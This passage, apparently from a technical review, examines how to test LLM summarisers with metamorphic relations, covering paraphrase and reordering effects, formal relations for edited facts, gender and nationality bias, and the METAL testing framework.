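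| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Dolly 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | −23.7 / −0.7 | −21.2 / −0.3 | −27.7 / −0.5 | −31.7 / −5.8 |
| XSum | +13.0 / +0.3 | −8.1 / −0.1 | −13.9 / 0.0 | −3.6 / −0.5 |
| News | −37.0 / −0.7 | −28.4 / −0.1 | −19.4 / +0.5 | −50.3 / −7.1 |
| Reddit | −24.1 / −0.8 | −13.1 / −0.1 | −13.9 / +2.1 | −13.2 / −18.8 |

Askari and colleagues conclude that the models are not consistent summarisers. They also found that the models drew on different sentences of the article after the paraphrase, though this happened much less in a smaller experiment at temperature zero.

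Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the original text. A Reddit user had written that something happened five years ago and that he was 18 now, which made him 13 at the time. In the paraphrase, he was 18 when it happened. Another paraphrase changed the description of a dog arriving at a farm from "dirt-covered and emaciated" to "badly injured".

An automatic similarity score does not reliably detect such changes. Askari and colleagues tried two other paraphrasing programs on ten sentences each, and both got higher BERTScores than Llama 2. But one gave a television presenter's age, 91, to another presenter, and the other left out that a man had emigrated in 1977. The researchers chose Llama 2 after reading the results. Other testers should also have people check a sample of the paraphrases.

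### Why a fall in ROUGE can overstate the harm

A model can cause a serious-looking drop in ROUGE-2, of 20 or 30 per cent, just by copying the wording of a paraphrased story. Suppose the reference summary of the library story is "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library." A model reads the original story and writes "The city council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library." The tester then paraphrases the first sentence of the story, and the model writes "City councillors decided by 7 votes to 2 to shut the library on Elm Street."

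The reference has 11 pairs of neighbouring words. The first summary shares 10 of its 12 pairs with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 score is 20/23, or 0.87. The second states the same facts but shares only three of its 14 pairs ("to 2", "2 to" and "Elm Street"), so it scores 6/25, or 0.24, which is 72 per cent lower.

The reference summary overlaps heavily with the original sentence, and the paraphrase replaces the words they share. Relevance paraphrasing makes this problem as large as possible because it picks the sentences that most resemble the reference.

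Askari and colleagues had Llama 2 summarise articles in which the relevant sentences had been paraphrased and, as a control, articles in which an equal number of other sentences had been. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2 fell by 19.8 per cent when the relevant sentences were paraphrased, but by only 3.6 per cent in the control. The size of the drop therefore depends on which sentences change, but the summaries didn't necessarily get worse, because a model that copied the new wording would produce the same pattern.

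BERTScore hardly changed for any model except Dolly. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because BERTScore varies little in practice. On Chen and colleagues' edited CNN and Daily Mail articles, systems with ROUGE-1 scores from 36 to 42 all had BERTScores between 87 and 89.

The human ratings are more informative. Students rated summaries from the XSum and Reddit datasets for faithfulness (0 or 1), coherence and relevance (both from 1 to 5). Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, faithfulness was 0.78 both before and after the paraphrase. Coherence fell from 3.46 to 3.39 and relevance from 3.27 to 3.12. These changes are small compared with the falls in ROUGE-2, but nobody rated the CNN/DailyMail or News summaries, where ROUGE-2 fell most.

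Students rated GPT-3.5's summaries as less relevant after the paraphrase, giving them 3.72 instead of 4.38 on XSum and 3.92 instead of 4.40 on Reddit. Its ROUGE-2 score on XSum rose by 13 per cent, even though the students' ratings fell. The paraphrase may not be the cause, because GPT-3.5 summarised the original articles in September 2023 and the paraphrased ones in December, and OpenAI updates its models regularly. In the smaller experiment at temperature zero, its ROUGE-2 score on XSum fell by 8 per cent.

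Askari and colleagues also ran each model twice on the unedited articles, and the average scores barely changed. For the three open models, BERTScore changed by less than a millionth of one per cent, which suggests that the second run reproduced the first almost word for word. If so, the rerun gives little information about ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-3.5, ROUGE-2 changed by 1 to 3 per cent, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the much larger changes in its scores after the paraphrase.

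Comparing scores against a reference can also hide a reaction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, tested three ways of training summarisers to resist edits: two existing methods, R3F and SMART, and their own, S²R². They edited the source articles and measured two things: how much of the summary's wording changed, and how much its ROUGE-L score changed. These are the results for a small version of BART on CNN/DailyMail, with the change in wording first:

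| Training method | Typos and deleted words | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3F | 75% / 9.5% | 67% / 6.1% | 86% / 8.7% |
| SMART | 14% / 0.1% | 14% / 0.1% | 88% / 1.8% |
| S²R² | 17% / 0.1% | 15% / 0.2% | 89% / 0.6% |

With SMART and S²R², a paraphrased article led to an almost completely reworded summary, yet the ROUGE-L score hardly changed, since two very different summaries can be equally far from the reference. Neither figure measures whether the summaries contain the same facts. The first column also combines a valid edit with random word deletion, which is doubtful because it can remove a "not" or a name.

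Li and colleagues argue that damage tends to concentrate in a few parts of a summary, such as a number or a conclusion, and that a score for the whole text can miss it. They propose splitting both summaries at punctuation marks and matching the segments by meaning. The drift of segment u is

dᵤ = Σᵥ Tᵤᵥ · (1 − cos(eᵤ, eᵥ))

where eᵤ and eᵥ are the embeddings of a segment from each summary, and Tᵤᵥ is the weight of the match between them. Their training method penalises the largest drifts as well as the average.

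The idea is sensible, but the results include scores only for whole summaries, so they don't show where the damage begins. Cosine similarity also tends to miss changed numbers, which the method is meant to detect. Matching single claims would probably locate the damage more reliably.

### The order of sentences and documents

Reordering the sentences of a document is a risky invariance test. News writers put the most important facts first, so moving the vote to the end of the library story suggests that it matters less, and a summary could then reasonably lead with the repair bill. Moving "Councillor Maria Ortiz opposed the closure" to the beginning makes it unclear which closure she opposed. In an account without dates, sentence order may be the only sign that the council first voted for the closure and then changed its mind.

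The relation holds much more reliably for sets of documents. If a program loads five news reports in alphabetical order, their order means nothing, so the summary should not depend on it. The relation fails when one report corrects another and only their order shows which came later.

Thota and Nilizadeh tested both kinds of reordering by moving a sentence from the top of a document to the bottom, or moving the first document in a set to the end. The table shows how often the original opening sentences appeared in summaries of sets from Multi-News, a collection of news articles.

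| Model | Original order | Sentence moved | Document moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87% | 20% | 11% |
| T5 | 83% | 15% | 9% |
| PEGASUS | 83% | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 29% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet | 91% | 35% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 95% | 16% | 12% |

The chatbots had coped well with typos, but they relied on the order nearly as much as the older models did. The result in the last column is more troubling, because an article's position in a set rarely reflects its importance. However, the figures count sentences rather than facts, and articles about the same event overlap, so a summary may have taken the same fact from another article that now came first. The drop therefore shows that the models changed their sources, but measuring how much information was lost would require comparing the claims in the summaries.

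Other studies look for position bias without moving any text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how closely summaries matched each part of their source. Across models and datasets, average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle, and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The bias toward the beginning is small, and some of it may be justified, since many texts open with their main point.

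Comparing the models with human summarisers helps to separate bias from good judgement. *ARC* (2025) examined which arguments models included in their summaries of long documents. In a collection of legal cases, the models favoured arguments from the beginning and end over those from the middle, but human summarisers did not, so the models were missing arguments that people thought important. In a second collection, the human summaries had much the same distribution as the models', so the pattern there may not be a fault.

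Changing the order of the input can make summaries unfair as well as inaccurate. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a study in which Olabisi and Agrawal sorted tweets by dialect before having them summarised. The summaries could favour whichever dialect group came first.

Newer models may be less affected. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, showed almost no position bias on multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents. Models with fewer than 32 billion parameters still showed a pronounced bias. These results may not carry over to summarisation, because choosing which facts to include in a summary is a different task from finding the right answer in a set of documents.

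A tester can measure the effect of order by rotating the reports. With four reports, four rotations put each report in every position once. If a fact found only in the third report appears in 90 per cent of the summaries when that report comes first and in 40 per cent when it comes last, position accounts for the difference, provided that the tester has done enough runs to rule out chance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) notes that order also affects language models used as judges, so a tester who uses one to compare summaries should show it each pair in both orders.

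### A reworded instruction

For this relation, the document stays the same and only the request changes. "Summarise this story in one sentence" and "Give a one-sentence summary of this story" should produce the same content. Rewording preserves the content only if the requested length, focus and kind of reader stay the same. Adding "for a local history newsletter" changes which facts the summary should include. Even adding "briefly" can change the content, because a shorter summary has to leave something out.

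The best recent evidence again comes from tasks other than summarisation. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword multiple-choice questions by changing the words, changing the sentence structure, or paraphrasing freely. The most damaging kind of rewording lowered average scores by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for GPT-5 and at most 1.2 for the Llama and Qwen models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that questions rewritten by a language model may be easier for other models because the wording is more standard. If so, tests using GPT-4o's paraphrases would underestimate the effect of real users' odd phrasings.

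To separate hard questions from unstable answers, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. V(item) measures how much the success rate differs between questions, and V(prompt) measures how much the result for the same question changes between versions of the prompt. A model's brittleness is V(prompt) / Var(Y), which was as high as one half for some models.

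The formula also works for summaries if Y records whether a particular fact appears. Suppose a tester tries four wordings of the instruction, and all four summaries give the council's decision but only two mention the repairs. The success rates are 1 and 0.5, so V(item) is 0.0625. The variance between wordings is 0 for the first fact and 0.25 for the second, so V(prompt) is their average, 0.125. Brittleness is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

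That figure could still be too high, because the repairs might appear in some runs but not others even when the wording is the same. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat V(prompt) as an upper limit on the effect of the edits. Anyone testing summaries should run each wording several times and subtract the variation between runs of the same wording.

Differences in length also complicate the comparison. Askari and colleagues asked for a fixed number of sentences, but Llama 2 produced exactly that number only 46 per cent of the time. When a model wrote too much, they kept a random selection of its sentences, which could make two summaries differ even if the model had reported the same facts in both. When testing the instruction's wording, it is better to compare the complete summaries and report their lengths. If one wording reliably produces two sentences and another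 produces five, the tester should attribute the missing facts to the length rather than count each one as a separate fault.

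## Which edits should change the summary, and how?

The simplest rule for an edit that ought to change the output is that the two outputs must differ. This rule works well when the output is a label. If a tester changes "The film was good" to "The film was not good" and a sentiment classifier still returns "positive", the classifier is wrong.

The rule detects almost no failures in free text. Suppose the tester changes the council's vote from 7–2 to 5–4, but the summariser still reports 7–2. If its wording varies from run to run, the second summary will nearly always differ from the first, so the summariser passes despite reporting the wrong count.

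Comparing meanings instead of wordings causes the opposite problem. "Difference" is the second most common output relation in the catalogue that Cho and colleagues compiled. They compared free-form answers with a similarity score, treating texts as similar above 0.8 and dissimilar below 0.4. A summary that correctly replaces "7 to 2" with "5 to 4" and keeps everything else might easily score 0.95 against the old one. The test would then treat the summary as unchanged and report a fault, even though the summary is correct.

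In their experiments, which did not include summarisation, the difference relations failed more often than most. The failure rate was 27 per cent both for swapping a word for its opposite and for adding a negation, and 39 per cent for removing keywords, compared with an average of 18 per cent for all 36 relations. Some of those failures were false alarms, because the edit had changed too little to require a new answer.

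For a test of a summariser to be useful, the tester has to specify how the summary should change when the document is edited. If f(x) is the summary of a document x, then K(f(x)) is the set of claims in that summary. The tester can ban a claim from the edited document's summary or require one. A banned claim must not appear in any run, because a false statement is an error even if other runs omit it. Whether a required claim appears depends on which content the summariser includes, so the tester has to count how often it appears over several runs.

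### Replacing a name or a number

If the tester replaces a with b throughout the document, the new summary should make the same claims as the old one, with the same replacement:

K(f(x[a → b])) = K(f(x))[a → b]

The tester checks this by making the same replacement in the old summary and seeing whether its claims match those in the new summary, as in an invariance test. The ban on the old value is even easier to check, because a program only has to search the new summary for it.

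Suppose the tester changes the vote in a story from 7–2 to 5–4 and summarises the edited story five times. Three summaries give the new count, one gives no count and one still gives the old count. The summary with the old count is wrong regardless of the other four. Leaving out the count is a fault only if summaries of the original story nearly always included it.

The search also has to cover "seven to two" and "7–2", and it will still miss "The closure passed by five votes", which repeats the old result without either number. The edit has to change every mention of the result too. If the article also mentions "a majority of five", changing only the vote count makes the article contradict itself.

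False alarms typically come from replacements that change the importance of a fact. A 5–4 vote is close enough to be newsworthy, so a good summary might lead with the narrow margin and drop the repair bill. Changing the vote to 6–3 would be safer. For the same reason, $3 million should become $4 million rather than $300 million.

### Reversing a claim

Let c be a claim in the document and ¬c its opposite. If the edit turns c into ¬c, the new summary must not contain c. If the old summary contained c, the new one should contain ¬c:

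c ∉ K(f(x′)), and if c ∈ K(f(x)), then ¬c ∈ K(f(x′))

In the library story, the tester could change "voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library" to "voted 7 to 2 to keep the Elm Street library open". A good summary would then be "The council voted 7 to 2 to keep the Elm Street library open, although it needs $3 million of repairs." An entailment model can automatically check whether the summary reflects the edit. Given the new summary and the sentence "The council voted to close the library", it should return "contradiction".

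Reversing the main point of a document is a strong test, because almost any summary has to include the main point. Reversing a side issue is a much weaker test. For example, a program that swaps words for their opposites might turn "after a long debate" into "after a short debate", but a summary that never mentioned the debate need not change.

The most common false alarm comes from an incomplete edit. If the edited story says that the library will stay open but a later sentence still reads "The building will shut in May", the story contradicts itself. The tester should rewrite every sentence that depends on the reversed claim. Ortiz can still oppose the closure, though she is now in the majority.

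### Deleting the only support for a fact

If the original document supports a claim and the edited one doesn't, the claim must vanish from the summary:

x supports c, and x′ does not support c ⇒ c ∉ K(f(x′))

After the tester deletes "Repairs would cost $3 million", any summary that mentions the $3 million is unfaithful. The program can therefore check faithfulness by searching for that one claim instead of comparing every claim in the summary with the whole document.

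The test is harder when the deleted fact is easier to guess. A model is very unlikely to guess $3 million, so nearly every summariser would pass. If the story had explained that the council was closing the library because few people used it, deleting that reason would be a better test, since a model might well supply a plausible reason of its own.

Guessable facts also cause the typical false alarm, because the rest of the text may still support them. Deleting "The library opened in 1962" does not remove the date if another sentence mentions the library's fiftieth birthday in 2012. Before the test, an entailment model or a person should check that the edited document no longer supports the deleted claim.

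Cho and colleagues' catalogue contains a stricter kind of relation, in which deleting part of a text must remove that part's contribution from the output and change nothing else. That suits a task such as listing every name in a text, but a summariser with a word limit may use the freed space for something else, such as Ortiz's opposition. The catalogue also lists removing sentences as an edit that should leave a summary equivalent, but this holds only if the summary did not use those sentences.

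### Adding an important fact, and a trivial one

If the tester adds a sentence with an important claim c, the claim should appear in the summary. If c is trivial, it should not:

- important: c ∈ K(f(x + c))
- trivial: c ∉ K(f(x + c))

The two tests are much more informative together. The tester might add "The mayor has promised to veto the decision" to one copy of the library story and "The mayor has promised to attend the next meeting" to another. Both sentences go in the same place and have nearly the same wording, so they differ mainly in importance.

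Suppose the veto appears in nine out of ten summaries. If the next meeting appears in one out of ten, the summariser selects content well. If the meeting appears in eight out of ten, the summariser probably tends to include the last sentence of a document, or anything about a mayor. A test with the veto alone would have missed this.

Most false alarms here are disagreements about importance. To reduce them, the tester can ask several people, before anyone sees the model's output, which facts a summary of the given length and purpose must include, and keep only the facts they all agree on. The veto takes up space, so the rest of the summary may change too, and the tester should check only for the new claim.

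### Joining two documents

A summary of two documents should cover the main points of both. Let M₁ and M₂ be the claims that appear in, say, at least nine out of ten summaries of each document on its own. Then

M₁ ∪ M₂ ⊆ K(f(x₁ + x₂))

provided that the joint summary may be about as long as the two separate ones together. The catalogue has relations of this shape as well, in which the output for a combined text must be the union of the separate outputs.

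Suppose the tester adds a second story to the library story: "The Oak Road swimming pool will reopen in June after $5 million of repairs." The summary should mention both the closure and the reopening. A program can check for each claim, and it should also check that the summary hasn't mixed up the stories. In "The council will close the library, which needs $5 million of repairs", every detail comes from the input, but the $5 million is for the swimming pool.

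A strict length limit is the most common source of false alarms. They can also occur when a summary sensibly merges two related points into a more general one, because a claim-by-claim check may count this as two omissions. The relation also fails if the second document corrects the first, because the summary should then leave out the old version.

### What invariance tests miss

A summariser that returned "The article describes recent events and the reactions to them" for every news story would pass every invariance test, since its output never changes. It would usually pass a faithfulness check as well, because the sentence is true of most news.

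A model could recognise a famous event, ignore the article and write about the event from memory. It would summarise a report on the first Moon landing well, even if the report were paraphrased or had typos or web links added. The table shows how both models would do in a range of tests.

| Test | Always the same bland sentence | Writes from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Any invariance relation | Passes | Passes |
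| Replace a name or number | Passes | Repeats the old value |
| Reverse a claim | Passes | Repeats the old claim |
| Delete the support for a fact | Passes | May still include the fact |
| Add a trivial fact | Passes | Passes |
| Add an important fact | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Join two documents | Covers neither | May cover both |

We can catch the bland summariser only with a requirement that applies whatever the first summary said, such as the one for the veto. The bland summariser passes every ban because it never mentions anything specific, and the requirement to update the vote count applies only if the first summary gave the count.

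The same problem can distort the results for ordinary summarisers. Suppose a tester changes a number in each of 200 articles, but only 40 of the original summaries mention that number, and four of the new summaries repeat the old value. The violation rate is 2 per cent of all articles but 10 per cent of the 40 whose original summaries included the number. The second figure is more useful, and a report should also state how many articles it is based on.

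### Facts the model already knows

To find out whether a model writes from memory, the tester has to edit the article to contradict something the model learned in training. If the edited article places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, a summary that places it in Paris is unfaithful, even though Paris is correct, because someone who relies on the summary would not learn what the article claims.

A summary might read "The article places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, although it is in Paris." This reports the article correctly and warns the reader about an error, but a search for "Paris" would flag it as a repeat of the old fact. Whether such a warning is welcome depends on the instruction, so the tester should decide before the test how to treat such warnings, and count them separately.

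Invented places such as Elm Street don't conflict with anything the model learned in training, so they can't reveal whether it uses memorised facts instead of the article. A tester needs documents about invented places and documents containing facts the model already knows. A simple way to sort them is to ask the model about each fact without showing it the article.

The closest large experiment tested question answering, not summarisation. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) examined systems that search a collection of documents for relevant passages and give them to a language model with the question. They took 300 questions from each of four financial question sets and from RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. They then applied 11 kinds of edit to the documents, the retrieved passages or the search settings, running 28,500 tests in total.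 GPT-5-mini wrote the answers.

Most of the edits, such as typos, stray code and irrelevant sentences, were meant to leave the answer unchanged. One edit added a passage that contradicted the fact behind the answer. After this edit, the answer was supposed to follow the new passage or acknowledge the conflict. Declining to answer also counted as a pass, but it counted as a violation after edits that left the evidence intact.

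The average violation rate ranged from 4.9 to 10.2 per cent, depending on the dataset and whether the edit came before or after the search. The rate was 11.5 to 27.6 per cent for contradictory passages and 1.9 to 9.7 per cent for typos. In one test, the original document said that a yoga studio had launched virtual reality meditation classes. The tester added a passage about a different new offering, but the system repeated the old answer word for word.

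Chance probably explains few of these violations, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong without the documents and right with them, in all ten trials. This also means the model rarely had a correct answer in memory, so the results provide little evidence about how often a model prefers its own knowledge to a document.

The 27.6 per cent is also hard to interpret because the edit added a contradiction without removing the original statement, so a system that gave the old answer might still have had some support for it. Kim and colleagues define following the new passage as correct, but they also describe a case in which the model adopted a false passage about an app's features. They count this as a fault, and a stronger model failed to repair it. If both ignoring and adopting the new passage can count against a system, the rate mixes two opposite kinds of behaviour.

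For RepLiQA, a language model judged whether the answers had changed as they should. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its decisions, and each agreed with 93 to 95 per cent of them. Only 12 of the 100 involved an edit that altered the evidence, so there is little evidence of how reliable the judge is when an answer should change. Most disagreements arose when the judge accepted two answers that differed in detail, such as "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023", and a test of summaries would need to catch that loss of detail.

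### Summaries of program code

Researchers have run similar tests on models that describe in words what program code does, though this is not text summarisation either. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) makes subtle changes to code and examines whether the model's summaries change too. Zheng and colleagues describe a related test of code reading in which the edits alter numbers or logical operators.

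For example, a function might go through a list and return the largest number. Changing one ">" to "<" makes it return the smallest. A summary that still describes the function as returning the largest number is wrong, even if the wording has changed, so here too the test has to specify the expected change.

Edits to code are easier to check than edits to prose, because a tester can run both versions on the same list and confirm that they behave differently. This rules out edits that change too little. There is no similar test for a news story, so someone has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

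An older variant, Mutation-based Consistency Testing, gives the model the altered code with a description of the original and checks whether the model notices the mismatch. This tests only reading, so a model that spots the error in the given description might still make the same error when writing its own.

### Changing a person's name

Some edits should change only one thing in the summary. If "Maria Ortiz" becomes "Helen Park" throughout the library story, the new name should replace the old one in the summary, but the councillor should still oppose the closure. The formula for replacing a name or number covers this case, but the main point of the test is now the formula's second half, that everything else stays the same.

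In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies. They replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest of the text unchanged, including the stated nationality. In one biography, they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a French champion, but the summary described him as born in Tokyo to a Japanese father.

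The researchers had predicted the specific error, so they could check for it automatically with a simple search of each summary for the nationality that went with the new name. With a version of BART trained to write one-sentence news summaries, the error appeared in 27 per cent of summaries when the inserted name was Asian, 13 per cent when it was European, 4 per cent when it was African and 3 per cent when it was American. PEGASUS, which copied much longer stretches of the text, had rates of 5, 1, 2 and 1 per cent for the same groups.

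The models might have memorised facts about the real people whose names were used, so Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rates were 26 per cent for Chinese names and 32 per cent for Vietnamese names, but only 4 per cent for German and 2 per cent for French ones. BART seems to have inferred nationality from the name itself. The errors were also most common for the nationalities that the underlying language model could most easily predict from a name before it was trained to summarise.

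These models are old, but the test is still useful. *AdvSumm* (2025) reuses the biographies to evaluate a training method meant to reduce bias.

### Changing a person's gender

Swapping a person's gender calls for changes to pronouns, titles and words such as "woman". Everything else should stay the same. If g is the swap, the relation is

K(f(g(x))) = K(g(f(x)))

so summarising the swapped document should give the same claims as swapping the summary of the original. A tester can swap the words in one summary and then compare the two as usual.

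*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports the largest such test on real records described here. Rickman took short descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in a London borough, and had Llama 3 correct the spelling and produce a gender-swapped version of each. A program then discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, leaving 617 pairs.

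Some records aren't suitable for this test. A history of mastectomy doesn't mean the same thing in a man's record as in a woman's, and domestic violence may not either, so Rickman removed records that mentioned them. Leaving them in would produce false alarms, because the summaries might differ for good reasons.

Four models summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019. Rickman compared how positive the summaries sounded, how many words they used on each of four themes, and how often each word appeared.

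The first comparison used three programs to measure positive and negative tone. Rickman dropped one because it gave different scores to the original records when only the gender differed. The other two gave Gemma's summaries more positive scores when they were about women. But the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so the programs can hardly have measured the same thing, and the word counts are easier to interpret. The table gives the number of words on each theme in summaries about women, then in summaries about men.

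| Theme | Gemma | Llama 3 | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 / 15,065 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 6,735 / 6,734 | 5,568 / 5,640 |
| Mental health | 3,351 / 3,623 | 2,930 / 2,912 | 1,608 / 1,704 | 1,426 / 1,379 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 / 2,014 | 1,854 / 1,844 | 742 / 753 | 728 / 716 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 / 22,153 | 14,958 / 14,767 | 6,323 / 6,684 | 6,232 / 6,470 |

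Gemma used about 5 per cent more words on physical health and 8 per cent more on mental health when the same record described a man. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any theme or individual word. BART used more subjective language about men, and both older models varied in which details they included.

Gemma also used different words for men and women. "Disabled" appeared 18 times in summaries about men and once in those about women, and "complex", as in "complex medical history", appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the person. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, but that the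 woman had "health complications".

Both summaries in that pair are faithful, so both would pass a faithfulness check. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the records and found only 18 cases of an invented diagnosis. The difference therefore came almost entirely from what Gemma left out. But *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found that gender bias in news summaries, where it occurred, was often linked to invented content, so a tester should look for both omissions and invented content.

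The models ran with sampling switched on, and Rickman did not summarise the same version repeatedly at the same length, so part of any single difference is due to chance. The significance tests for the themes also treat each word as a separate observation, even though six summaries came from each version of a record, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. But about 400 artificial records gave a similar pattern, with significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so Llama 3's good result here may not extend to other documents.

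Total counts can miss a difference that matters to one person. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times about women and five times about men, a difference that is not statistically significant. In one pair, however, BART added that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but did not add this to the man's summary, and a care manager might act on that statement.

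## What have metamorphic testing frameworks found, and how many of their alarms are false?

METAL and LLMORPH are frameworks that check a relation on thousands of documents by editing the texts, running a language model on both versions and comparing the outputs. Both report a violation rate, the share of tests in which the relation failed. Some violations are false alarms, so a violation rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model went wrong in 20 per cent of the tests.

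### METAL: labels and summaries side by side

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, tested six tasks. Three of them return labels: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and news classification. The other three return text: question answering, summarisation, and listing the ten most important pieces of information in a passage. For labels, the output has to stay identical after the edit:

M(x) = M(P(x))

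For summaries and other free text, the two outputs only have to be close:

D(M(x), M(P(x))) ≤ α

Here M(x) is the model's output for the text x under a fixed instruction, P(x) is the edited text, D is a distance between two outputs, and α is the threshold.

To compare the two summaries, Hyun and colleagues used an embedding model to measure their similarity sentence by sentence, then averaged the results. A pair passes if its average is high enough, with the threshold set at 0.6.

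The instruction specified five sentences, and averaging their similarity scores can hide a serious error. If four sentences stay the same (similarity 1) and the model replaces the fifth with something unrelated (similarity 0), the average is 0.8 and the pair passes. A false sentence on the right subject would lower the average even less, since embedding similarity tends to stay high when only the facts change.

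The models were PaLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a compressed version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Each task had 100 texts and ten kinds of edit, and the researchers made every edit with an ordinary program and with each of the three models. They repeated everything five times. They started a new session for each request and varied whether the original or the edited text came first, so that a model could not repeat an answer it had just given.

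Violation rates were generally lower when the models output labels than when they wrote free text. PaLM and GPT-3.5 had similar rates on all six tasks. Llama 2 had the highest rate on every task except the top-ten list. Its rate on summarisation was 0.99, meaning that nearly every edit of any kind led to a summary that counted as different.

The edits alone are unlikely to explain such an extreme rate. Llama 2's summaries of the same article may often have scored below 0.6 even without an edit. In Askari and colleagues' experiments, a larger version of Llama 2 often wrote too many or too few sentences. If a program pairs sentences by position, one extra sentence at the start shifts every pair, which can be enough to lower the average sharply.

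Hyun and colleagues measured ordinary variation between runs by running the original texts five times for each of the four ways of editing, which gave 20 outputs per text. PaLM's outputs hardly varied except on the top-ten list, while those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 varied about equally on most tasks. However, they reported this variation as an average distance, and to correct the 0.99, a reader would need the share of output pairs from unedited texts that fall below the 0.6 threshold.

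Llama 2's outputs on the top-ten list varied the least of the three models', but this result is no more reassuring. When the model failed to understand the text or the instruction, it often returned a stock set of recommendations, which made its outputs stable in much the same way as those of a classifier that always answers "sport".

### What METAL's rates can and can't support

METAL's results do not establish that language models are less robust at summarising than at labelling, because the two tasks count violations differently. Labels are compared exactly, but a pair of summaries counts as a violation if its similarity falls below a threshold chosen by the tester. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs of summaries, 20 have a similarity below 0.5, 45 below 0.6 and 80 below 0.7. The model's violation rate is then 20, 45 or 80 per cent, depending on which threshold is used. Comparisons between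 models on the same task are safer, though a model that varies its wording more will still look less robust than it is.

Some of the relations are doubtful too. METAL classifies removing random sentences as a meaning-preserving edit, on the grounds that replacing them with dummy text would do more harm. In summarisation, the edit preserves meaning only if the summary did not use the removed sentences.

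Other edits went wrong when a program or a model carried them out. One question asked what is really bad for the body although people keep doing it. After the program replaced words with synonyms, it asked about something "truly regretful for the dead body". Hyun and colleagues did not count how many violations came from such edits. They dealt with the problem through a score for the effectiveness of each edit:

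E = V × Q

V is the violation rate and Q is the quality of the edit. A program calculates Q as the average similarity between the sentences of the original and edited texts, multiplied by the number of sentences after the edit divided by the number before. If the similarity is 0.98 or more, the program sets Q to 0 for that text, on the assumption that the edit did nothing.

The score ranks unreadable texts lower, but it can't separate a good test from a bad one. An edit with a violation rate of 0.3 and a quality of 0.9 scores 0.27, the same as an edit with a violation rate of 0.9 and a quality of 0.3, although most of the second edit's violations may come from texts whose meaning it changed.

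The 0.98 rule also discards some of the cleanest tests. Suppose a typo lowers the similarity of one sentence in a 20-sentence article to 0.7 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average is still 0.985, so the edit gets a quality of zero. If that typo made a model leave out the main point, the failure would be real and important but add nothing to the score.

By this score, the most effective single edit for summarisation was "l33t", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("apple" becomes "4ppl3"). Hyun and colleagues also calculated how much each edit adds, on average, to combinations of the best five edits. Synonyms added the most for summaries, followed by random extra words and l33t. For the three label tasks, nearly all the leading edits changed single characters. Text length may explain the difference, because the articles for summarisation had 10 to 20 sentences, while the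 texts for the label tasks typically had one or two.

METAL tests fairness in sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and question answering, but omits it for summarisation because a significant connection between the two seemed hard to establish. Rickman's later study found such a connection in summaries of gender-swapped care records, where Gemma described the same health problems in different terms for men and women.

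### A search for cheap and damaging edits

Testing every edit on every text takes a lot of computation, and testing combinations of edits takes far more. METAL's 240 relations can form 28,680 pairs, and even more groups of three or four. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) looked for small sets of relations that expose many failures with little computation. They tested sentiment analysis and summarisation with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

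The search aimed to maximise V × Q while using as few input and output tokens as possible. Q was again based on the similarity between the original and edited texts. In the paper's example, an edit with a violation rate of 0.33 and a quality of 0.87 scores higher on V × Q (0.29) than an edit with a violation rate of 0.68 and a quality of 0.11 (0.07).

They used genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidates over many rounds:

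1. Create 100 random groups of relations. Each group has between 3 and 30 relations, and each relation applies between one and four edits to a text.
2. Try every group on 50 texts drawn from product reviews and news items, and score it on both objectives.
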